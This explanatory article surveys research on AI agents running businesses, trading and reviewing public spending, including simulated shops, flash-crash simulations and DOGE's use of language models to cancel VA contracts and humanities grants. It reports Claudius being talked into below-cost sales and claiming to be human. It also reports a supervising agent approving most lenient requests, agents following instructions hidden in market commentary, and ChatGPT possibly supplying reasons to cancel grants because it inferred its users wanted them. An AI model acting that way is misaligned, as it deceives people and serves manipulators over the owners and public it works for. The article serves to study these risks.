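Some Robinhood customers have their agents compete against one another or against their own trading. The Information reported this in July and thought the firms involved probably still found it hard to judge how well agents trade. Researchers have built trading tests for models, including AI-Trader, which uses real-time markets, and StockBench, which uses stocks.

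These contests can reveal an agent that ignores its limits or makes reckless bets, but they are bad at identifying skill. Suppose eight agents with no skill trade for a month, and each has an expected return of zero with a standard deviation of 10%. If their returns are independent and normally distributed, the winner will gain about 14% on average through luck alone.

Running the contest for a few more years would do little to separate skill from luck. Suppose an agent beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, and its yearly lead varies with a standard deviation of 20 points. After T years, the uncertainty in its average lead is 20/√T points. The lead reaches twice the uncertainty, a common threshold for ruling out chance, after (2 × 20 / 5)² = 64 years. Developers will have replaced the model many times by then. A customer can learn more from a month's record by checking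 whether the agent kept to its strategy, how far the account fell at its worst and what the model cost to run.

Simulated businesses avoid part of this problem because researchers can run the same years repeatedly and inspect every decision. They also test whether an agent can manage limited resources when its earlier choices restrict its later ones, which trading contests mostly leave out.

### Eleven years as finance chief

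In EnterpriseArena, a simulation described by Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, a model runs the finances of a consumer-lending company for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash and no debt. If its cash ever falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. Each month, the model can make up to 20 enquiries, such as checking the cash balance or projecting future cash flow, and then choose one action:

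- **Close the books.** The company reconciles its records and produces accurate accounts. Otherwise the model has to rely on fragments and old reports.
- **Raise funds.** The model asks for a loan or offers shares. Loans are easier to get but add interest and repayments. Shares add no regular costs, but each successful sale makes the next one harder.
- **Wait.** The company carries on for another month.

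A model can't close the books and raise money in the same month, so if it chooses to raise money, it may be working from the wrong numbers. The funds also take one to six months to arrive. Suppose a company has three months of cash left and its request has a 50% chance of success. If the request succeeds, the money has a 50% chance of arriving within three months, so the request has only a 25% chance of saving the company.

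Only 16% of runs lasted all 132 months. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the simulated economy turned bad, because most models had built up little cash while money was easy to raise. Two finance professionals who took the same test survived. They built up a large reserve in the first 20 months, and 94% of their actions went to closing the books and only about 3% to asking for funds. They still raised more than twice as much as the best model, because 75% of their requests succeeded, compared with 24% of the model's.

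Two models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 examined the company at the start, then waited in 99% of months, relying on increasingly old information until the cash ran out. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, made repeated forecasts but never closed the books, and it put off raising money until it was nearly too late. Its plan was too optimistic from the first month, and each new forecast reinforced it.

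This error compounded differently from a steady series of independent slips. A constant 1.4% monthly risk of failure would also leave about 16% of companies alive after 132 months, but the failures would be spread across the whole period instead of clustering in the downturn. GPT-5.4 made much the same mistake about forty times in a row, and it did no visible harm until the economy changed. An owner who checked only whether the company was solvent would have seen no problem for three years, while checking when the model last closed the books would have revealed it within months.

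The 16% figure seems to leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which survived half of its runs. It matches 8 survivors in 50 runs, while averaging the survival rates of all eleven models gives 19%. The two human professionals may have had an advantage. They had the same years of experience as the two experts who checked the simulator's accounts, so they may be the same people and may have known how it worked.

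Han and colleagues also stress that Qwen3.5-9B survived 80% of its runs, while the 397B model from the same family survived 20%. Each model had five runs, so the smaller one survived four and the larger one survived one. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in five if the two models were equally good. All eleven models date from March 2026 or earlier, so none is among the best available now.

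### Losing to a fixed rule

*OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a smaller business. Each model ran a simulated outdoor-equipment rental shop for 200 days, with about 1,100 booking requests. It set prices, bought and sold equipment, accepted bookings and decided how much stock to keep back from walk-in customers. Each day began with a fresh session, so the model had only business records and its own notes to tell it what had happened before.

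For comparison, the researchers wrote a fixed rule called Calendar. It kept the same twelve products at fixed prices, allowed a day for cleaning between rentals, and accepted a booking only if the booking was expected to make money and the equipment was expected to be ready. Every manager started with a business worth about 3,400 yuan and ran it in the same two simulated worlds.

| Manager | Average value added (yuan) | Average bookings served | Result against Calendar |
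|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.1 Sol | +2,557 | 254 | Better in both worlds |
| Calendar (fixed rule) | +1,120 | 157 | – |
| GPT 6 Luna | +947 | 207 | Better in one, worse in one |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | +736 | 263 | Better in one, worse in one |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +636 | 297 | Worse in both |
| Kimi K3 | +155 | 239 | Worse in both |
| GLM 5.2 | −231 | 244 | Worse in both |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −573 | 295 | Worse in both |

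Calendar served the fewest bookings. It also took in less rent than any of the four models it beat in both worlds, but its costs were lower by an even larger amount. An owner who judged the managers by how busy the shop was would have picked Opus or DeepSeek.

Each model had only one run in each world, so the order in the middle of the table could easily change. The models also had no general way to write and run their own programs, which many agents now have. An agent with that ability might have written something like Calendar and concentrated on the decisions a fixed rule handles badly. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but these results are much closer to the current best than EnterpriseArena's.

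They also matter to Robinhood's customers, who can use GPT-6 Luna free until the end of the year. Renting out tents is a different job from trading shares, so Luna's score can't predict how it will trade. But someone who wants to buy $100 of a fund every Monday doesn't need a language model, and a fixed rule has no way to change the plan between purchases.

### Errors of arithmetic, memory and commitment

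Arithmetic caused surprisingly few of these failures. The builder's account of the Lobstar Wilde transfer suggests that a lost memory caused it, though Whale Alert reported that observers suspected a misplaced decimal point. DeepSeek finished last in OutfitterBench, but when two bookings needed the same sleeping bag, it correctly worked out that it should pay 7.86 yuan to cancel a 13.20-yuan booking and keep one worth 73.50 yuan. Ordinary software can do the calculations that agents get wrong.

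Memory is harder to fix. DeepSeek had repeatedly and correctly applied the rule that returned equipment needs cleaning before anyone else can rent it. Late in one season, it noticed that it had promised three chairs for a day when only one would be clean. It reasoned that same-day reuse must be allowed because the booking was already confirmed, and wrote this in its notes for the next day. The chairs came back on time but were still being cleaned when the customer arrived.

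More thorough notes would have helped Lobstar Wilde, which lost a true fact. But they could make DeepSeek's problem worse, because it saved a false fact and more notes could carry the error into later decisions. An agent's rules and balances are safer in records that it rereads before each action and can't rewrite.

Even when an agent has all the facts, it can make an error of commitment, which means failing to check a new promise against an old one. GPT 6.1 Sol, the best manager in the test, owned one long-lasting lantern. It looked up an existing booking for the lantern, then accepted another for overlapping dates and described it as feasible. The second customer collected the lantern first, so the shop had to cancel the original booking.

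Huang and colleagues measured how often an agent's confirmation of a booking left an earlier one short of equipment. On average, this happened in roughly 2–5% of confirmations for Sol, Luna and Opus, and 14–20% for the other four models. In a shop that confirms hundreds of bookings, even a 2% rate produces several broken promises. The simulated shop accepted any booking without checking future stock. A real shop could use booking software that refuses overlapping rentals, which would have prevented the lantern error regardless of the model.

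### Being talked into bad deals

The same software wouldn't stop an agent from agreeing to a bad price. Huang and colleagues found 77 pairs of bookings in which Opus and Sol rented the same equipment to the same customer on the same dates. Opus charged less in 75 of them, and its total rent was 30–37% lower. After customers rejected a quote, Opus kept recommending lower prices in its notes. The customers were simulated, followed fixed rules and couldn't plead, flatter or lie.

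In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Staff persuaded it to sell products, especially tungsten cubes, far below cost. At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

In a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, Claudius ran on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 and did much better. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claudius could also now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions now required it to research prices and delivery times before giving a quote, which Anthropic considered one of the most effective changes. Staff had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which may explain some of the improvement.

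Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also reduced the shop's revenue. When Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many weaknesses. An owner who pays for a second agent to approve the first one's spending could find that it approves almost every request.

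Determined customers could still talk the agents into mistakes. One employee persuaded both agents to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January, but before they signed, a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Another convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the manager. Claudius eventually announced that a member of staff had been elected the company's chief executive.

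Anthropic suspects that many of these problems arise because models are trained to be helpful, so an agent negotiates as if it were doing a friend a favour. If so, making models more intelligent may not be enough to fix them. But all the models used in the shop are now more than a year old, so the experiment is weak evidence of how easily a customer could fool today's best models.

The shop's losses stayed small partly because Claudius had no way to pay suppliers and had to ask a human before buying anything. In *Project Deal*, a later Anthropic experiment, Claude agents traded employees' belongings and closed deals without asking the employees. Someone giving an agent a real budget could start with the shop's arrangement and let the agent make small purchases alone only after its requests have been sound for some time, including when sellers pressured it.

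## Many AI agents in one market

A spending limit protects an owner from their own agent, but not from the combined effect of thousands of agents. Suppose thousands of agents each hold $30,000 of the same company's shares and sell when bad news arrives. Each sale is reasonable and too small to move the price much by itself. But if all the sales arrive within a few minutes, there may not be enough buyers, and the price can fall far below what the company is worth.

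Automated trading contributed to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell about 9% and recovered within the hour. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) reports that the crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion and attributes it to trading algorithms with similar rules of thumb.

Four conditions make a crash more likely when AI agents trade in a market. Agents that share a model tend to interpret news the same way, and agents that share a news feed receive it at the same time, so their failures are correlated. If their orders also arrive in the same few minutes, buyers have little time to respond. Agents also watch the price, so a fall caused by some sales can lead other agents to sell, creating a feedback loop.

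### What ten agents' opinions are worth

Averaging many forecasts works because the errors partly cancel out. Suppose n forecasters have errors of equal variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, while the average of n independent forecasters would have variance σ²/n. The group is therefore only as good as a smaller number of independent forecasters:

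effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten forecasters count as ten independent ones if the correlation between them, ρ, is 0, but as only one if ρ is 1. As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5, even a million forecasters count as about two.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between agents' errors in a simulated prediction market, where traders bet on answers and the price serves as the group's estimate. The traders were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4 independent forecasters. A separate test of four small models found an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, which also gives about 1.4. Increasing the number of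 agents to 40 raised this only to about 1.5.

Part of the similarity came from preference training, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. In one model with 8 billion parameters, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Using different models helped more than adding copies of the same one. The correlation between different models was about 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

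The figure of 1.4 shouldn't be applied directly to trading, because the agents were answering two-choice questions about common misconceptions, not forecasting markets. People also tend to get the same hard questions wrong, so ten people would probably be worth fewer than ten independent forecasters too.

### More capable models may agree more

Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 scenarios to measure how similar their trading decisions were. They removed the part of each model's trades that the gap between a share's price and its value could explain. The remaining parts of their trades were more similar between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

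This is consistent with the benefit of mixing models, because Begin and colleagues compared different models with copies of one model, while Ross and colleagues compared only different models. But it suggests that buying several strong models from different companies gives less protection than a firm might expect. In this test, averaging any number of models could at most halve the variance of a single one, so by the formula above they were worth about two independent models. The evidence is thin, since all 21 pairs came from the same seven models.

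Agreement among agents can also be useful. When Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with language models in a simulated market, the price followed the share's true value more closely. They then gave every agent the same commentary, claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the pricing error was then five to seven times as large as with random traders. The commentary also told agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured whether they would follow instructions hidden in it.

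### From one false headline to a crash

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) studied how shared decisions could lead to a crash. Wang and Saxena first reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and none both recorded a news item's source and required a second source to confirm it. The most widely used design, TradingAgents, took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration.

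Seven of the designs had released code, and none of it included a stop-loss or a limit on holdings that was enforced outside the model. One paper described a risk agent and a stop-loss that were both missing from its code. However, none of the seven programs could place an order. They are research prototypes, and commercial products may have better controls. The danger is that someone connects a prototype to a brokerage account and assumes that its code contains the limits described in the paper.

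The researchers then tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares and saw recent prices, sometimes with an unsourced headline about an investigation into the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Without a headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after a steep fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought after a fall.

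The models resisted some real hoaxes, partly because they had memorized them. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when shown a famous hoax from 2013, but in 96% when the researchers changed one name in the text. A bank that tested an agent on well-known hoaxes could therefore overestimate how well the agent would handle a new one.

Wang and Saxena put these measured decisions into a simulated market for a single stock worth $100 a share. Up to 800 agents each held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. Other simulated traders bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above. The researchers counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. With DeepSeek's decisions, the false headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, the market crashed in every run, whichever model made the decisions.

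The speed of the sales matters more than their size. In a run without agents, one large seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The other traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. They could absorb the sales once the price was about $2.50 below $100 (200/80), which is close to the 2.6% fall in the simulation.

The 400 agents also hold 120,000 shares in total, and those that see the headline hold about 112,000 of them. But they sell within four minutes, at around 467 shares a second, so the price has to fall by about 467/80 ≈ $5.80 before buyers can keep up. The average fall was 9.6%. It exceeded this estimate partly because each agent sold everything in one order, and partly because each sale moved the price more once trading became volatile, as happened in 2010.

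### Making an ordinary fall worse

Agents can also deepen a price fall they didn't start. Wang and Saxena simulated a sell-off that lowered the price by 9.2% without any agents, about as much as in the 2010 flash crash. With 400 agents following DeepSeek's decisions, the price fell by 17.3%. The first drop left the agents with losses, which made them more likely to sell, and their sales pushed the price down further.

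The fall nearly doubled only with the worst of the three models. It was 10.8% with Gemini's decisions and stayed at 9.2% with Luna's, because Luna didn't sell on price changes alone. A single stress test can't show whether a model is safe to deploy widely. Luna would have looked like the safe choice in this one, but markets with enough Luna agents crashed every time after the false headline.

When the DeepSeek agents made a decision every minute instead of every four minutes, the same fall grew to 35.9%. Speeding up one agent so that it can escape a crash sooner may help its owner, but if other developers do the same, the result may be worse for everyone.

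### Why the exchange's pause didn't start

US exchanges already pause trading in a large stock when its price moves too far from its recent average. In the simulation, the price couldn't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading paused if it stayed at that limit for 15 seconds. Trading didn't pause in any of the 300 runs with a false headline and 200 or 400 agents, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the average fell along with the price.

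The pause did start in the 2010-sized sell-off, about twice per run. With 400 DeepSeek agents, it reduced the fall in the price from 17.3% to 12.9%. Wang and Saxena also tested three controls outside the language model. Two of them, a freeze on new orders and limits on each agent's losses and holdings, worked better than the pause. The table shows the average deepest fall in the price with 400 DeepSeek agents.

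| Control | False headline | Smaller sell-off | 2010-sized sell-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze on new orders after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Limits on each agent's losses and holdings | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and limits together | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

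Requiring a second source protected against the false headline but not against the sell-offs, because agents were reacting to the price rather than to news. The check also depends on the second source being reliable. When it failed for half of 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs, but in none when the freeze and limits were also in place.

The loss limit worked because it stopped an agent from trading. A stop-loss, which sells the shares once losses reach a set level, made the shocks worse. With stop-losses, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each round of sales triggered more stop-losses. Individual investors are commonly advised to use stop-losses, so an owner could easily add one and believe it made the agent safer.

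One objection to freezing orders is that the bad news may be true. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the share's real value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. But the freeze also caused some unnecessary halts. In a quiet hour, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

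### How far to trust the simulation

The result that 200 agents can crash a market applies only to a thinly traded stock. In a market ten times deeper, causing a crash took roughly ten times as many agents, or somewhat more. Each simulated agent had $30,000 in the same share, whereas Robinhood's agent customers have averaged about $8,000 of trades in total since May. Even many such accounts would probably have much less effect than the simulation suggests.

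Real agents don't all work at the same pace either. When the simulated agents' decision times varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, but 600 still crashed it in 97%. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. Spreading out the orders raises the number of agents needed for a crash, but crashes can still happen.

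The three models had to answer with an order and could not look for confirmation first, though many real agents could. None of them is among the strongest current models. The simulated buyers also knew the share's true value and never left the market. Real buyers might step in with more money or withdraw in fear, so the simulation could overstate or understate the effect. It provides much better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular number of agents.

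### Investors who fear one another's exit

Investors may withdraw from a fund just because they expect others to, so a run can begin without false news or a falling share price. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI investors behave in this situation.

Their simulated fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can withdraw early. Anyone who withdraws gets 1. The fund has to sell 1.25 of its assets for every 1 it pays out, so withdrawals hurt those who stay. If W investors withdraw, each investor who stays gets

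2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1. With θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody withdraws, which is better than leaving. If 29 others withdraw, staying pays only about 0.79. Both a full run and no run at all are therefore stable outcomes, and what each investor should do depends on what they expect from the rest.

One group of AI investors used Q-learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which action earns the highest reward. They all withdrew when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. The other group was 30 copies of a DeepSeek language model. When the fund was clearly weak or clearly strong, the copies all made the same choice. In between, they split, even though they had identical prompts. Their written reasoning showed different beliefs about what the others would do.

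The researchers changed the payoff so that the fund could default, paying either in full or nothing, with the same average return as before. The language models behaved much as before, but the Q-learning investors became more dangerous because they withdrew too often. After some early losses, they stopped staying in the fund, so they never learned that staying paid off on average.

Agents that share a model therefore don't always make the same decision. They did in Wang and Saxena's headline test, where the models treated the news as a clear reason to sell, but not where several answers were defensible. Anand and colleagues used only one language model, from 2025, and each investor decided once without seeing the others withdraw. In a real run, investors can see withdrawals as they happen, which might lead a divided group to make the same decision.

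### Do AI traders copy one another?

The best evidence against the fear that AI traders will herd comes from a Federal Reserve experiment. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a laboratory study of 32 finance professionals, replacing the professionals with four language models. Each trader received a private clue about an asset's value and could see what earlier traders had done. The models followed their own clue in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models disregarded their clue because of earlier trades in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and when the models did so, they usually traded against the crowd.

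This is good news about one kind of herding, in which traders ignore what they know and copy others. But agents that never copy anyone can still sell together if they all receive the same clue, as they did after the false headline. Hansen and Lee say their study doesn't cover the risk from shared models, but one of their variations hints at it. When they used red for good news and green for bad, the models rarely made rational decisions. A shared quirk like this could mislead many independent agents at once.

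Other experiments give conflicting results on how closely the models behave like people. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that language models reproduce known patterns of human investor behaviour and that this measurably affects market stability. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that different models behaved very differently in a market of six agents. The four models in the Federal Reserve study are also well over a year old, so its percentages may not hold for current models.

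Evidence from real markets is scarce. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a finding that orders for shares in hard-to-read companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. This could be because investors relied on the same model, but the finding doesn't show that AI agents caused the change. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to agents in live markets.

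### Preventing the risk or stopping it in time

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in April that firms had not yet deployed AI agents in ways that threatened the financial system, but that this could change rapidly (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. She warned that agents responding in the same way to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress.

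Breeden argued that regulators now have to ask whether the whole system can observe and contain what agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly. The Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. It is also considering market-wide controls that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse.

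In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) doubt that stopping agents after trouble starts would be enough. They describe a shared model as a risk that adding more agents can't dilute, much like the limit of 1/ρ in the formula above. They conclude that monitoring can't remove this risk and that regulators should limit dependence on any one model in advance. Lee also co-authored the experiment in which AI traders herded less than people, but that result is compatible with this view because the experiment left out shared models.

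Nagaraj and Lee's argument assumes that no review can intercept an irreversible action in time. That isn't true of Wang and Saxena's crash, where the orders arrived over four minutes and a freeze after the first sharp fall could block most of the rest. If every order had arrived in the same second, the freeze would have come too late and Nagaraj and Lee would be right. They use illustrative numbers, so their work can't show how often orders in real markets would arrive too fast to stop.

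Using several models is also only a partial solution. When Wang and Saxena mixed their three models equally, the 2010-sized fall with 400 agents was 12.8%, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek alone. But the false headline still crashed the market in 92% of runs with 200 agents, the same as with DeepSeek alone, because all three models sold on the news. Mixing models helps only when they respond differently, and no single firm can check this because it doesn't know which models its competitors use. A regulator could require firms to disclose their models, then test the most common ones on the same scenarios and see how many sell.

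## Deciding what public money is spent on

Governments sometimes use AI systems to choose which spending to cut. A bad spending decision harms people who had no say in using the system, such as patients whose hospital loses a maintenance contract, whereas the owner of a trading agent bears most of the loss from a bad sale.

In a spending review, officials define what they want to cut, read the files, classify each one, check the results, decide and hear appeals. Two US cases from the spring of 2025 left enough records to show what went wrong at most of these steps. Both involved the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office that President Trump created that January to cut federal spending. In February, he gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants.

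The first case took place at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals for military veterans. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at DOGE, wrote a tool that used language models to mark contracts as "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and reported in June 2025 that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia had no experience in government or health care, and he finished the first version of the tool on his second day.

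The second case took place at the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research, museums and archives. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel. In early April 2025, they ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Scholars' and writers' groups sued, and the judge, Colleen McMahon, reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and testimony in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

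### Defining what to cut

Lavingia's instructions told the models to mark any contract that wasn't "directly supporting patient care". Hospitals also depend on many services that don't involve patients directly. The tool flagged internet service for VA offices because it was several layers removed from care. It also flagged work on medical records and billing, even though it described that work as essential. In a separate analysis of the instructions, ProPublica found that nearly every justification used some form of the phrase "direct patient care".

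The objective was wrong because the tool applied a stand-in for what the department needed. A stronger model might have detected the ambiguity, but it couldn't have determined which support services the department was willing to lose.

The tool flagged more than 500 contracts as work that VA staff could do themselves. That depends on whether the department has staff to spare, which isn't stated in a contract. The department had a hiring freeze at the time, and officials wanted to cut about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 jobs.

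At the humanities endowment, Fox asked ChatGPT the same question about each project: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He didn't define DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. The words "at all" meant that even the slightest connection counted. A whaling museum's new exhibition counted as DEI because its description included the word "inclusive". Congress had told the endowment to support work that reflects the diversity of American culture, so a question this broad was bound to flag much of the work it was meant to fund.

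### Reading part of the file

The VA tool read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the department already had under contract.

The opening pages of a contract contain little more than a summary, so the tool often lacked the information it needed. In one case it recorded every field as "not found" but still marked the contract as munchable, on the grounds that nothing showed the work was essential. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. If Lavingia had given the tool a third option, "cannot tell", it could have passed such contracts to a person.

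A tool that reads too little of each contract can also miss contracts that match the criterion. The tool had instructions to flag DEI work, but it flagged very few contracts for that reason. Procurement experts said DEI was unlikely to appear in the first few pages.

Fox and Cavanaugh gave ChatGPT even less information, only the short project descriptions in a spreadsheet. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had not read the grant applications or looked at project websites. Outside experts, the endowment's staff and an advisory council had all reviewed the projects before the endowment funded them, and the second review overturned their decisions using a small fraction of the information.

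### The $37 billion mistake

The VA tool also extracted each contract's value. It recorded about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Two short calculations show how wrong this was:

- total value: 1,100 × $34 million ≈ $37 billion
- error for the smallest contracts: $34 million / $35,000 ≈ 970 times too high

These contracts were only about 1.4% of the department's 76,000. If the rest had been worth as much on average, the department would have had $2.6 trillion in contracts. Adding up the column would have exposed the error. Sorting it would have too, because the same figure appeared more than a thousand times.

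ProPublica says the tool hallucinated these values, but attributes some of the errors to the tool having an outdated version of the contract or picking up an irrelevant number from the page. Whether the tool invented a value or misread one, the solution is to have ordinary software, not a language model, look up contract values in USASpending, a public database that already lists them.

Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the values. A wrong value can misdirect reviewers, even though it doesn't cancel a contract by itself. Anyone who began with the largest apparent savings would have started with the wrong contracts.

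### Sorting grants into yes and no

Fox's prompt required ChatGPT to begin with "Yes" or "No" and then explain its answer, all in fewer than 120 characters. Many of the explanations made little sense. A language model writes its answer in order, so an explanation written after the verdict can't improve the verdict. Some models reason before they answer, but the ruling doesn't identify the model Fox used.

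| Project | ChatGPT's reason for linking it to DEI |
|---|---|
| History of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | It describes the industry's influence on local officials |
| Edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It helps people understand Roman history and law |
| Restoration of the oldest building in Albany, New York | It preserves Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
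| Digital copies of old Boston Pops concert broadcasts | It shares valuable cultural heritage |

A better model or a clearer definition might have prevented these errors, but other answers matched what Fox wanted. ChatGPT linked a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, to DEI because the massacre affected Black civil rights. Fox testified that he agreed because the film focused on "a singular race", so better software would not have saved its grant.

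McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. This is plausible, but the wording "relate at all" could have produced many of the same answers even if ChatGPT had inferred nothing about what its users wanted. Fox could have tested this by rewriting the question so that "yes" counted in favour of keeping a grant. If the answers had changed, he would have known that they didn't depend only on the content of the projects.

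ProPublica found a similar bias in how DOGE revised the VA tool. The instructions corrected past mistakes only where the tool had failed to flag a contract. Lavingia thought these corrections probably followed a complaint that the tool wasn't aggressive enough. If a developer corrects only missed cancellations, the tool will tend to flag more contracts that the department needs.

### Who made the decision

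Lavingia's main defence is that the tool's output was only advice. He told ProPublica that he gave the list to VA employees, that no contract ended "without human review", and that he would never recommend simply following his code's output. The department said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each contract several times before cancelling it.

It is unclear how thoroughly staff reviewed Lavingia's list. VA employees said that earlier in 2025, before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel. An internal email limited each defence to 255 characters.

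The cancellations don't show how much the tool influenced the department either. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts that the tool had flagged and the department had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research. The department said it had ended nearly 600 contracts. If it had chosen those 600 at random from its 76,000, about 16 would have been among the 2,000 that the tool flagged. The true overlap may be higher than ProPublica's count, because the department had not released a full list. The tool may therefore have had a large influence or almost none.

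The humanities case is clearer. The endowment's staff had already rated its grants for links to DEI and other subjects. Fox used ChatGPT on grants they had rated as not applicable, then combined its results with theirs. He sent the list to the endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who didn't know that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons.

McDonald still noticed that some of the reasons were weak and asked DOGE to spare those grants. Fox and Cavanaugh refused and sent the termination letters under McDonald's name. The government could not identify any case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT and kept a grant. Reviewers often defer to the machine. McDonald didn't, but he had no power to stop the cancellations.

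ChatGPT can't be blamed for all the losses. The cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants, while only about 40 awarded under President Biden survived. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that DOGE cancelled because it had marked them as DEI. Roughly 420 others therefore lost their funding without that mark, about ten times as many as survived, so a "no" from ChatGPT rarely saved a grant. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate" as far as possible. A perfectly accurate classifier might have changed the stated reasons for many cancellations more than the number of grants cancelled.

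### The court's answer and the long appeal

The government's lawyers argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this on 7 May 2026, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's.

McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. Cancelling them for their viewpoint would have been unconstitutional even if ChatGPT had classified every grant correctly. The ruling does not forbid agencies from using AI to review grants, and she accepted that a new administration can set lawful priorities for future grants.

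Recipients had little chance to object before they lost the money. Federal rules let them challenge some terminations, but the letters took effect immediately and claimed that exceptional circumstances made the usual notice impossible. The letters mentioned neither ChatGPT nor the reason it had given, so a recipient couldn't point out that ChatGPT had got the project wrong. The court didn't learn about the tool at first either, because none of the 27 documents the government initially produced showed any use of AI. The evidence emerged after McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents.

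The delay made the harm harder to undo. Some scholars had taken leave from teaching because their grants required it. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports that McMahon temporarily blocked the terminations in July 2025, but according to her final ruling, they were still in effect the following May. The ruling cancels the termination letters but does not require the government to pay the grants immediately.

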